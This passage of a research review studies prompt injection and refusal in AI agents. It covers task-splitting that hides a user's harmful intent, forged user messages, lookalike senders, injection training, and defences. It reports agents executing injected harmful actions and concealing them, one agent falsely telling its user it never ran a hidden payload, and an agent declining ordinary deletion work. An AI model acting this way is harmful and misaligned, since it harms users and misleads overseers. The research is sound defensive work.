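Sonnet 4.5 refused much less often as CoAct-1's operator than it did alone. OS-Blind tested whether this was because the planner split each task into small, separate subtasks that hid what the user was trying to do. The test used 43 tasks that Sonnet alone had consistently refused at the first step and that CoAct-1 had never refused. For each one, OS-Blind joined the planner's subtasks into a single list and gave Sonnet that list in place of the user's instruction.

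In a rerun with the original instructions, Sonnet did harm in 27.9% of the tasks, compared with 79.1% with the list. Sonnet was also asked to infer the user's aim from the list and the first screenshot and write it out as one instruction. This didn't help, as Sonnet then did harm in 86.1% of the tasks.

The choice of tasks probably exaggerates the difference, because the researchers picked tasks in which Sonnet had been safe alone and unsafe as an operator. But chance is unlikely to explain a rise from 12 tasks to 34.

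The researchers present this as a danger of multi-agent systems. It is also evidence against timing being the main cause of missed harm. Sonnet still received the entire list at the first step, when it is supposed to be most likely to detect harm, but it usually went ahead when the list was worded differently.

CoAct-1 provides similar evidence. Its operator receives each subtask as a new task, so a model that checks every task on arrival should get more chances to refuse when the planner splits the work finely. But the check helps little if the harm isn't visible in the subtask. In a further test on 80 tasks, when the planner could hand over up to ten small subtasks, the operator refused in one task and the planner in five. When the planner had to describe the whole job in a single subtask, the operator refused in two and the planner in 15.

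### How the Claude agents missed the hazards

The researchers also read the Claude agents' runs and found three types of failure. One is inspection failure, in which the agent never looks at the evidence. In the code-injection tasks, for example, both models read the project's README and ran its setup scripts without opening them.

In a judgment failure, the agent sees the harmful content but doesn't treat the next action as something to refuse. Opus 4.5 reproduced an abusive message word for word in its reasoning and then emailed it. It also identified a website as a betting platform and wrote the user a strategy guide for it.

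A detection failure happens when the agent sees the evidence but is fooled by the disguise. Sonnet mistook fake pop-ups for real system dialogs, while Opus often recognized them as fake.

Only the inspection failures look like missing checks. In the judgment failures, the agent recognized the problem and continued anyway, so checking the same content again might not have changed anything. Opus could also start checking late in a run. In one task, it opened an emailed script at the ninth step before running it, and had refused by the twelfth because the script was written to steal login credentials. It inspected suspicious standalone files but not scripts inside a tidy software project, a difference that has more to do with what it trusted than with how many steps it had taken.

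### Refusals that come later

Agents can refuse midway through a run if the hazard becomes visible only then. In SEAM, the benchmark in which harm appears only when the agent combines facts from different screens, Zhou and colleagues found that no run stopped at the opening email. About half of the runs that stopped did so at the booking form. Even when the user's instruction stated the danger, no agent refused on the instruction alone. The agents opened the item and the form, and stopped once the page confirmed what the user had told them. Many of these stops were questions to the user rather than strict refusals.

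Zhou and colleagues also tested whether an extra check late in the run would help. They copied runs of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash up to the page where one more click confirms the booking. In one copy the agent continued, and in the other they first asked it whether the action should go ahead. Asking reduced harmful bookings by only 5.3 percentage points without extended reasoning and 11.5 points with it.

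The agents' answers depended on where they had read the crucial fact about the client. They said to stop in 29% to 45% of harmful tasks when the fact was in the booking site's own record, but in only 2% to 14% when it was in an email several screens earlier. The set-up kept only the current screenshot and the previous two, so the email had probably dropped out of the agent's context and couldn't inform a late check. Missing context may be less of a problem with injection, because the user's original request normally stays in the context and the agent can compare a new instruction with it.

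Agents can also refuse direct requests late in a run. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* compares how often phone agents refused misuse requests at the first step with how often they refused at any point on a real phone. The refusal rate rose from 37.9% to 76% for GPT-5.4, from 4.4% to 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 7.5% to 20% for Seed-2.0-Pro.

The size of the rise is uncertain. The first-step figures cover 1,381 tasks and the others only 50, so part of the rise may come from the choice of tasks. A third test, on 144 tasks, showed almost no rise, with GPT-5.4 refusing 38.2% of them. But that test fed the agent screenshots from a recorded run and ended as soon as the agent departed from the recording, so it would have missed many late refusals.

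### Early and late injections

Cao and colleagues varied when agents saw injected instructions on VPI-Bench's imitation email and messaging sites. In the early version, the malicious text was visible in the agent's first screenshot, for example as the first email in the inbox. In the late version, it appeared only in a later screenshot, for example as the last email.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 was more vulnerable to the late injections and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to the early ones, though both versions of the attack remained highly effective. If agents in general checked only at the start, both models should have been more vulnerable to the late injections. But the two sites have only 39 computer-use cases in total, and the comparison counts attempts and successes, so it doesn't show when either model explicitly refused. An agent might also stop before it reaches the last email, making late injections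 look weaker than they are.

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* examines that last problem. Its agents have no screen and alternate between reasoning and calling simulated tools. Each of 20 scenarios has a harmless task that takes three tool calls, and the malicious instruction appears in the output of one tool, from the first to the fifth. The table shows what GPT-4o-mini did in the 20 trials at each position.

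| Position of the instruction | Never reached | Reached but not followed | Followed | Followed, as a share of those reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tool | 2 | 6 | 12 | 67% |
| Second tool | 13 | 3 | 4 | 57% |
| Third tool | 13 | 5 | 2 | 29% |
| Fourth tool | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Fifth tool | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The attack success rate fell from 60% at the first tool to 20% at the second and 10% at the third, the opposite of what the timing explanation predicts. Most of the fall occurred because agents finished the user's task before reaching the instruction. No scenario needed a fourth or fifth tool, so agents could reach those positions only by making extra calls.

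Among agents that reached the instruction, the share that followed it also fell. One possible reason is that a few ordinary results make the task clear, so an injected instruction looks irrelevant. But agents reached the instruction in only seven trials at the second tool and seven at the third, and the scenarios that get that far may differ from the rest. Whether an agent had seen the instruction was also inferred from the number of calls it made. These results don't support the idea that late injections are more dangerous, but there are too few trials to show that they are safer.

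Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed the injected instruction at any position. But in 9 of the 20 trials with the instruction in the first tool's output, it made no tool call and so never saw the attack. Four of those nine were the data-deletion scenarios, in which it declined the user's own task, said it lacked permission or recommended doing the job by hand. Its reluctance to carry out direct requests therefore looked like perfect resistance to injection.

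### Rejection and bypass

The study distinguishes two ways an agent can read an injected instruction and not follow it. In principled rejection, the agent recognises the instruction as illegitimate and declines it. In incidental bypass, the agent carries on with its task because the instruction is irrelevant to it. Both outcomes leave the user equally safe in that run, but a bypass involves no judgment about harm.

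Principled rejection and bypass are hard to tell apart in practice. In the study's own example of principled rejection, Haiku read an instruction to change someone's permissions, then reported that the audit was complete and needed no action. It never mentioned the instruction. By the definitions used here, that run contains neither a refusal nor recognition, and it could just as well be a bypass. The study's count of resisted attacks combines the two.

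Counting injected requests that an agent merely passes over as refusals overstates how often its refusals carry over from direct requests. Suppose an agent refuses 50 operations when its user asks for them directly. When the same 50 requests are injected through a web page, it explicitly declines 10, passes over 25 and carries out 15. Refusal carried over for 10 of the 50 operations, or 20%. Counting every operation left undone as a refusal would give 35 of 50, or 70%.

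The extra 50 points could disappear if the attacker made the injected instruction look relevant to the task, as the experiments on disguise showed is possible, because bypass depends on the instruction being irrelevant. A refusal based on the harm itself should hold up better. Bypass doesn't explain every failed attack, since Claude Opus 4.6's output reported recognising the injection in every RTC-Bench case it avoided.

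One way to estimate how often agents skip injected tasks for reasons other than harm is to inject a harmless task that is equally irrelevant to the user's request, such as creating an empty note. If an agent skips harmless tasks as often as harmful ones, its inaction is not evidence that it refuses harm.

### Separating timing from source

To separate timing from source, an experiment would present the same harmful request in four ways.

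| Source | At the start | Midway |
|---|---|---|
| User | In the opening message | In a follow-up message |
| Stranger | On the page that is already open | On a page the agent reaches later |

Let R be the agent's explicit refusal rate in each condition. The usual comparison is between a user's opening request and a page the agent meets midway, and it splits into two parts:

R(user, start) − R(page, midway) = [R(user, start) − R(user, midway)] + [R(user, midway) − R(page, midway)].

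The first bracket measures the effect of timing, and the second measures the effect of source. If agents check only at the start, they should refuse the user's follow-up about as rarely as the request injected through the page, and the first bracket should account for most of the gap. If source matters more, they should refuse the follow-up about as often as the opening request but still follow the injected one.

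A follow-up message could complicate this, because it begins a new turn and may prompt the agent to check again. Comparing the page at the start with the page midway avoids the problem, since neither involves a new user message.

As in a test of disguise, the operations should be harmful in themselves, and the wording should state the harm equally plainly in all four conditions. The agent should also reliably refuse these operations when an opening message requests them. Every condition should include the harmless errand as a control.

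Zhou and colleagues have already tested parts of this design by moving a single warning sentence between places. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, without extended reasoning, went ahead with the harmful booking in 58.3% of runs when the warning was in the requester's email. The rate fell to 14.4% when the user quoted the requester's warning in the instruction, and to 7.6% when the user gave the warning directly. They attribute most of the difference to the channel and little to the speaker. But a warning in the instruction also comes at the start of the run and stays in the agent's context until the end, so timing could explain some of the effect.

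Their method of copying runs would help test whether an agent responds differently to direct and injected requests at the same point in a run. They replayed runs up to the same page 3,094 times, and none diverged. An experimenter could make two identical copies of a run up to its sixth step, then send the request as a user message in one and show it on a page in the other.

The experimenter could also add steps before the request appears, using steps that advance the user's task in some runs and idle steps in others. If refusals become rarer only after steps that advance the task, the agent's commitment to the task is a likelier cause than the number of steps.

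## Whether training closes the gap

Ordinary refusal training could close the gap between direct and injected requests if a model that learned to refuse harmful requests from users also learned to refuse injected ones. Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this most directly in *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained one version of an agent on threats from users alone and another on threats from both users and tools, then tested each version against both kinds of threat.

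### Training on users, with and without tools

The researchers, from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, trained two models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. They rewarded the agent for carrying out an ordinary request at once, refusing a malicious one without calling any tool, and asking the user to confirm a risky one. In one example, a user claiming to be the system administrator asked the trained agent to remove some temporary files, and the agent paused for approval because deletion is irreversible. If a tool's output contained malicious instructions, the agent had to warn the user and wait for a decision.

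| Model and added training | Malicious users: correct response | Malicious tools: correct response | InjecAgent: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, none | 0.9% | 0.0% | 36.8% |
| 7B, users only | 99.2% | 44.8% | 26.7% |
| 7B, users and tools | 99.9% | 92.5% | 28.3% |
| 14B, none | 5.6% | 0.0% | 12.4% |
| 14B, users only | 97.3% | 10.9% | 51.4% |
| 14B, users and tools | 99.2% | 94.6% | 3.0% |

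(The "correct response" columns come from the team's own tests. InjecAgent is a public benchmark of instructions injected through tools.)

Training on users alone made the models behave almost perfectly towards malicious users, but little of this carried over to malicious tools, especially in the larger model. On InjecAgent, user-only training made the 14B model about four times as vulnerable. The 7B model did make the substantial gains that Sha and colleagues report from user training on this benchmark, but the 14B model improved only on a harder set of attacks, from 43.6% to 34.2%.

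The reward rules may be one reason for the damage. They reward immediate action whenever the user's request is ordinary, as it always is in an injection attack. A model could therefore learn to stop checking once it judges the user's request harmless. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 7B model trained by the same method became slightly safer.

Adding tool threats to the training helped a lot on the team's own test, but a language model generated both the training cases and much of that test, so they probably resemble each other. On standard InjecAgent attacks, the 7B model trained on both threats did no better than the one trained on user threats alone. The 14B model improved sharply, from 51.4% to 3.0%. Both 14B versions became much worse at calling tools in general, scoring about 68% on a function-calling benchmark where the original scored 95.5%. Because both lost about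 the same amount, that loss doesn't explain why only one of them resisted the injections.

The tool training may also have made the model less cautious with users. On a public set of risky user prompts, the 14B model handled 88.8% safely with user-only training, but only 43.5% with both user and tool training. The version with both still refused nearly all the malicious prompts in the team's own test, so the loss may be limited to unfamiliar or merely sensitive requests.

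These figures don't show how often agents that refuse a harmful request from a user also refuse the same request when it is injected through a tool, because the user requests and the injected ones were for different operations. On the public benchmarks, Sha and colleagues also counted a request for confirmation as a success, which isn't a refusal, and the training rewarded the agent for going ahead once the user said yes.

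### Training only on injections

Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHazard*, trained agents against injections without any malicious users. They had language models build simulated software environments, find places where an attacker could write, and plant instructions there. They first trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on successful runs without attacks, then used reinforcement learning on 329 attack cases with the reward

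R = R(task) − R(injected),

where R(task) measures how much of the user's task the agent completed and R(injected) how much of the attacker's.

This formula does not reward the agent for refusing or for warning the user. The agent gets the full reward if it finishes its task and ignores the injected text, whatever that text asks for. Like instruction hierarchy training, this training could succeed completely and leave the agent's refusal rate under injection at zero.

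On AgentDojo, a benchmark built by other researchers, the attack success rate fell from 29.2% to 18.3% for the 8B model and from 14.2% to 7.2% for the 4B model. Both models also completed more of their users' tasks, so they had not become safer by doing less. On the team's own benchmark, the 8B model's rate fell from 36.1% to 18.1%, but most of that drop came from the training on clean runs, and the 4B model improved by only about two points.

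Resistance to one kind of attack may not extend to others. Mou and colleagues also tested GPT-5 on injected tasks presented in six styles. It completed 1.2% of them in a style common in older benchmarks and 33% to 59% in the other five. Mou and colleagues didn't test whether training changed how often their models refused harmful requests from users. Their agents also called tools directly instead of working from a screen.

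### When injection training makes an agent less careful

Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama trained to resist prompt injections, using pairs of responses in which the preferred one ignores the injection. It followed about half the injected instructions in RTC-Bench's defence tests. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested whether it had also learned to respect the limits of what its user had asked for.

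The researchers wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed in one clause, which either claimed that someone had already authorised the user's assistant to reply or neutrally said that a reply from the assistant would be fine. The user asked the agent either to read and summarise the emails or to deal with them and send replies. The table shows how often each model sent an email.

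| Model | Summarise only: neutral | Summarise only: claims authority | Replies allowed: neutral | Replies allowed: claims authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign 70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

When the user had asked only for a summary and the incoming email falsely claimed authority, SecAlign sent unauthorised emails in 88.2% of cases, against 54.0% for the model it was built from. The false claim accounts for only three or four points of either rate. The main problem is that whether SecAlign sent an email depended little on what the user had asked for. For emails claiming authority, permission to reply raised the original model's sending rate by 44 points and SecAlign's by only 12.

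The set-up encouraged the agent to send replies, because the system message told it to act without asking first when the user's instructions, a verified policy or ordinary norms made a reply appropriate. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that SecAlign was trained for a simpler situation, in which outside text should never lead to an action. SecAlign also relies on developers to put untrusted text in a separate message role, so its behaviour may depend on where the emails appear.

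In a second test, the two models were told to summarise emails from LLMail-Inject, a collection of injections written by people, and to flag anything suspicious. Neither model sent anything, but Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign 54.6%. Training against injection had therefore made the model recognise fewer attacks without changing the outcome, so its users would less often learn that someone had tried to attack them.

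These results are a serious warning about one method, but they don't show that injection training generally has this effect. With the same system message, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent an unauthorised reply in about one of 150 sampled cases. It was far more vulnerable to emails that a second instance of the model wrote to deceive it. The attacker's first email succeeded in 61.4% of cases, and the success rate reached 96.7% within three series of up to 15 attempts. The most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user that gave permission. In one case, Claude recognised that a claim of permission in the original email came from a third party, and it flagged the email as an injection. When the attacker's version put the claim in a forged user message, Claude treated it as something the user had said.

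### How far the impossibility argument reaches

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian use these attacks to support a broader argument that draws on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind it is, and the conditions for passing it on. Attackers who can't change the norms can lie about one of these facts, choosing a lie that would make the action they want appropriate if it were true.

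Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. In one case she has, and in the other the attacker has made it up. If the agent has exactly the same evidence in both cases, it must pay the refund with the same probability, p, in both. The probability of being fooled in the false case is p, and the probability of wrongly blocking the refund in the true case is 1 − p, so

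p + (1 − p) = 1.

At least one of the two error rates must be 50% or more. Neither training nor an outside checker that sees only the same evidence can avoid this. The argument differs from Li and Zhao's claim that weights cannot hold action safety, because it concerns missing information and applies to any decision-maker.

The proof is correct, but the paper's title is a stronger claim than the theorem. An agent with p = 0 never falls for the attack, but it also blocks real refunds. The theorem also applies only where two such indistinguishable cases exist, and it doesn't prove that they exist for any particular agent. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state this limit and add that a trusted way of checking the claim would remove the ambiguity. In the refund example, a call to the department head would be enough.

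For a computer-use agent, the usual check is to ask the user. Let q be the share of such cases that are attacks, C the cost of carrying out an attack and B the cost of an unnecessary question. Asking is cheaper whenever

qC > (1 − q)B.

If wrongly stopping SSH is 1,000 times as bad as asking a needless question, the agent should ask even if only one case in 500 is an attack. This calculation doesn't account for the fact that people who see many such questions tend to approve them without reading, so asking becomes less useful the more often the agent does it.

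The argument applies least to operations that are harmful in themselves, because it depends on the action being appropriate in some cases. A ransomware attack on a hospital is never appropriate, whoever claims to have approved it, so an agent can refuse every such request, from its user or from a stranger, without blocking anything legitimate. The trade-off therefore applies to operations that are acceptable only with permission, which include most deletions and settings changes.

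Even there, current models don't seem to have reached the limit. In another experiment, a user delegated a certain kind of work to the agent, and a colleague later asked for something outside it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied in 29.9% of cases when it had seen no earlier requests, and in 7.0% when it had first handled several within the delegation. GPT-5.4 improved less, from 36.2% to 24.5%. When a single email mixed an authorised request with an unauthorised one, GPT-5.4 carried out the unauthorised one in 34% of cases, but never after the user said that outside communication needed approval. The same instruction reduced GPT-5.2's rate from 65% to 12%. Many failures therefore came from vague delegation, which a user can fix by adding a sentence to the instructions.

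### Where robustness stands

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes the largest public test of injection alone, a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Attacks succeeded between 0.5% of the time (Claude Opus 4.5) and 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). In the computer-use scenarios, the success rate was 3.13% overall, 1.1% for Opus 4.5 and 16.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models were more vulnerable in these scenarios than with ordinary tools, where the rates were 0.6% and 8.9%.

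The low rates partly reflect the organisers' definition of success, which in most scenarios required the agent to carry out the harmful action and hide it in its final reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 carried it out in 1% to 3%. Even so, people found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios.

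Other conditions favoured the attackers. They could see the conversation and knew which action they needed to trigger. The organisers turned off extended reasoning for most models and asked companies to turn off their external safeguards.

Robustness depended more on which company had trained the model than on general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored similarly on a difficult science test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often as attacks on Kimi. Across all models, the correlation between science score and attack success was weak (−0.31) and could easily be due to chance. This is indirect evidence that training matters, but it doesn't show which part of the training helped.

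The organisers later replayed 2,679 successful attacks. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. This comparison exaggerates the improvement because some of the attacks had been developed against the older model.

### Rejecting the source or refusing the operation

A model can decline an injected instruction because the operation is harmful or because the person who wrote it has no authority. Low attack success rates don't distinguish the two, but they predict different behaviour when a harmful request comes from the user. Yang, Bibi and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Harm*, provide unusually useful evidence on this. (They are a different team from the one behind RiOSWorld.)

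Twelve models worked on tasks in finance, law and consulting, in shared workspaces containing 115 to 328 files. Each model faced 180 attack cases. In 120, the attacker's instructions were in files or messages that the agent might read. In the other 60, the user unknowingly asked the agent to run a helper script written by an attacker. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

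| Model | Attacker's instructions: cases where the agent saw them | Attacker's instructions: attacks that succeeded | User asks for the attacker's script: attacks that succeeded (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59 | 0 | 51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 107 | 16 | 44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85 | 34 | 60 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 97 | 50 | 52 |

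Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Astra never carried out an attack that began with text in the workspace. But when the user asked for the attacker's script, the attack succeeded 60% of the time with Sonnet 5 and 85% with Astra. These results are consistent with agents that mainly check who is asking. In one run, an agent found an instruction in a spreadsheet and ignored it because it "did not come from the user" and didn't match any real tool.

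Opus 5 more often looked at what the operation would do. In one task, it read the script before running it and found that the code forwarded the user's one-time passwords. It refused to run the script and advised the user not to run it. The user had made the request, so Opus 5 was objecting to the operation rather than to the source of the request. It left the task unfinished and scored zero for usefulness.

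Lack of authority was probably not the only reason Sonnet 5 and Astra didn't follow the attacker's instructions. In 15 of the 120 cases, the user had told the agent that it could follow instructions in the workspace. Sonnet 5 saw the attacker's instructions in nine of these cases and Astra in four, and neither followed them. Sonnet 5 also sometimes read a script first and rejected it because of what it did.

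The harm was also harder to see in the scripts, because an agent had to open the file to find it, and some scripts were in a compiled form that it couldn't easily read. Astra tried to read one, failed, and ran it anyway. In another run, Sonnet 5 ran a script, then inspected the code and recognised the attack. It told the user that it had never executed the hidden part, but the mailbox showed that it had forwarded the email.

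Yang and colleagues ran each case only once. There were no successes for Sonnet 5, but its true rate could be as high as about 3% even if the 88 cases were independent. The comparison between companies is also uneven, because the Claude models ran at their highest reasoning setting and Astra at a low one. The contrast within each model is more reliable.

Rejecting instructions by source works well until an attacker can imitate a trusted source. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* includes ten hard attacks run through Anthropic's computer-use interface with its standard safety classifiers. Opus 5 resisted all ten and finished every task. Sonnet 5 failed twice, both times because of an email from an address that closely resembled a colleague's. It sent a sales report to the impostor. Sending the report was the user's own task, so a model checking for harmful operations would have had nothing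 to refuse.

Dominik Seip and his colleagues, who ran that test, argue that training and classifiers can reduce such failures but can't guarantee against them. They instead built an agent from two models. The planning model sees a screenshot in which everything a stranger could have written is blacked out. The other model reads the whole screen but can't act, and can return only specific kinds of value, such as a date or a package name. Before the planning model can act on a value, a program checks it against a source the attacker doesn't control, such as the user's contact list.

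No attack succeeded against this design. On tasks adapted from RTC-Bench, where attacks on the same models without protection succeeded 38.5% to 46.2% of the time, it still completed more than 80% of the users' tasks. Without attacks, it finished only 30.6% to 38.9% of a small set of ordinary desktop tasks, compared with 58.3% for the unprotected agents. Some of those tasks depended on information that no trusted source could confirm, such as a seller's description of a laptop. The design blocks more work in return for security, which is the trade-off that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe. It offers no protection against a harmful user, because it treats the user's instructions as trusted.

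### Agents that learn from approval

Training can continue after release if an agent learns from its user's reactions. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* that this learning can undo resistance to injection even when the user is honest and no attacker interferes with it.

The experiments used the OpenClaw framework with two ways of learning. In one, a separate model reads the agent's past conversations and writes skills for it to use in later ones. In the other, reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. During the learning phase, a simulated user asked the agent to read a file or message and complete the task described in it, then praised it for doing so. In the test, the user asked only for a report or summary of new content, but a stranger had inserted a similar task into that content.

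Averaged over five kinds of task, attack success rose by 14.0 to 48.8 percentage points with learned skills and by 3.0 to 39.3 points with reinforcement learning, depending on the model. The largest rise was for GPT-OSS-120B with learned skills, from 4.7% to 53.5% after only 12 conversations. Reinforcement learning had an uneven effect, raising attack success in 8 of 15 combinations of model and task.

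Wang and colleagues call the cause authorisation conflation, meaning that the agent learns to carry out any task in a file, not only those the user asks for. They tested this by changing the conversations that the separate model used to write skills for Qwen3.8-27B.

| Learning phase | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| 12 conversations with praise for doing the task in the file | 35.8% |
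| The same 12 requests, with criticism for doing it | 0.0% |
| 12 praised read-only conversations, no task in the file | 0.0% |
| The 12 praised task conversations, plus 12 read-only ones with no task in the file | 35.0% |
| The 12 praised task conversations, plus 12 with praise for leaving an unrequested task alone | 5.8% |

Adding harmless reading practice made almost no difference. The agent learned most of the distinction only after it was given tasks it should leave alone and rewarded for leaving them alone. These controls are convincing for one model and one kind of task, creating a file.

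The researchers then tested whether the habit extended to harmful instructions. They gave Qwen3.8-27B seven skills that told it to execute embedded tasks, then showed it 27 harmful instructions, each placed in six posts. Some involved deleting files or inventing calendar events, neither of which had appeared in the learning phase. The agent carried out the harmful action in 119 of 162 conversations, compared with 1 of 162 without the skills.

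The researchers used earlier results to choose both the skills and the instructions, so the 73% rate doesn't estimate how often this would happen in ordinary use. They also didn't ask for the same operations directly, so in the conversations without skills, the agent may have ignored the posts rather than refused the operations. If it had objected strongly to the operations themselves, a few skills about following instructions in files should have had less effect. It seems to have been safe without the skills mainly because it didn't take instructions from posts.

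One library of learned skills had the opposite effect. It told Qwen3.8-27B to check where an instruction came from and to ask whether the user wanted the file created, and no attack succeeded in 40 tests. The same model had written this library and the harmful ones from similar conversations, so a developer couldn't assume that a safe result would recur.

Wang and colleagues tested a standard defence on two agents that had learned to carry out tasks they found in tool results. The defence put markers around everything a tool returned and told the agent to act on tasks there only with the user's authorisation. Attack success fell from 97.5% to 47.5% for the agent that had learned through skills and from 95.0% to 37.5% for the one that had learned through reinforcement learning. When the defence failed, the agent reported that it had created the file "as requested", although the user had asked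 only what the document said.
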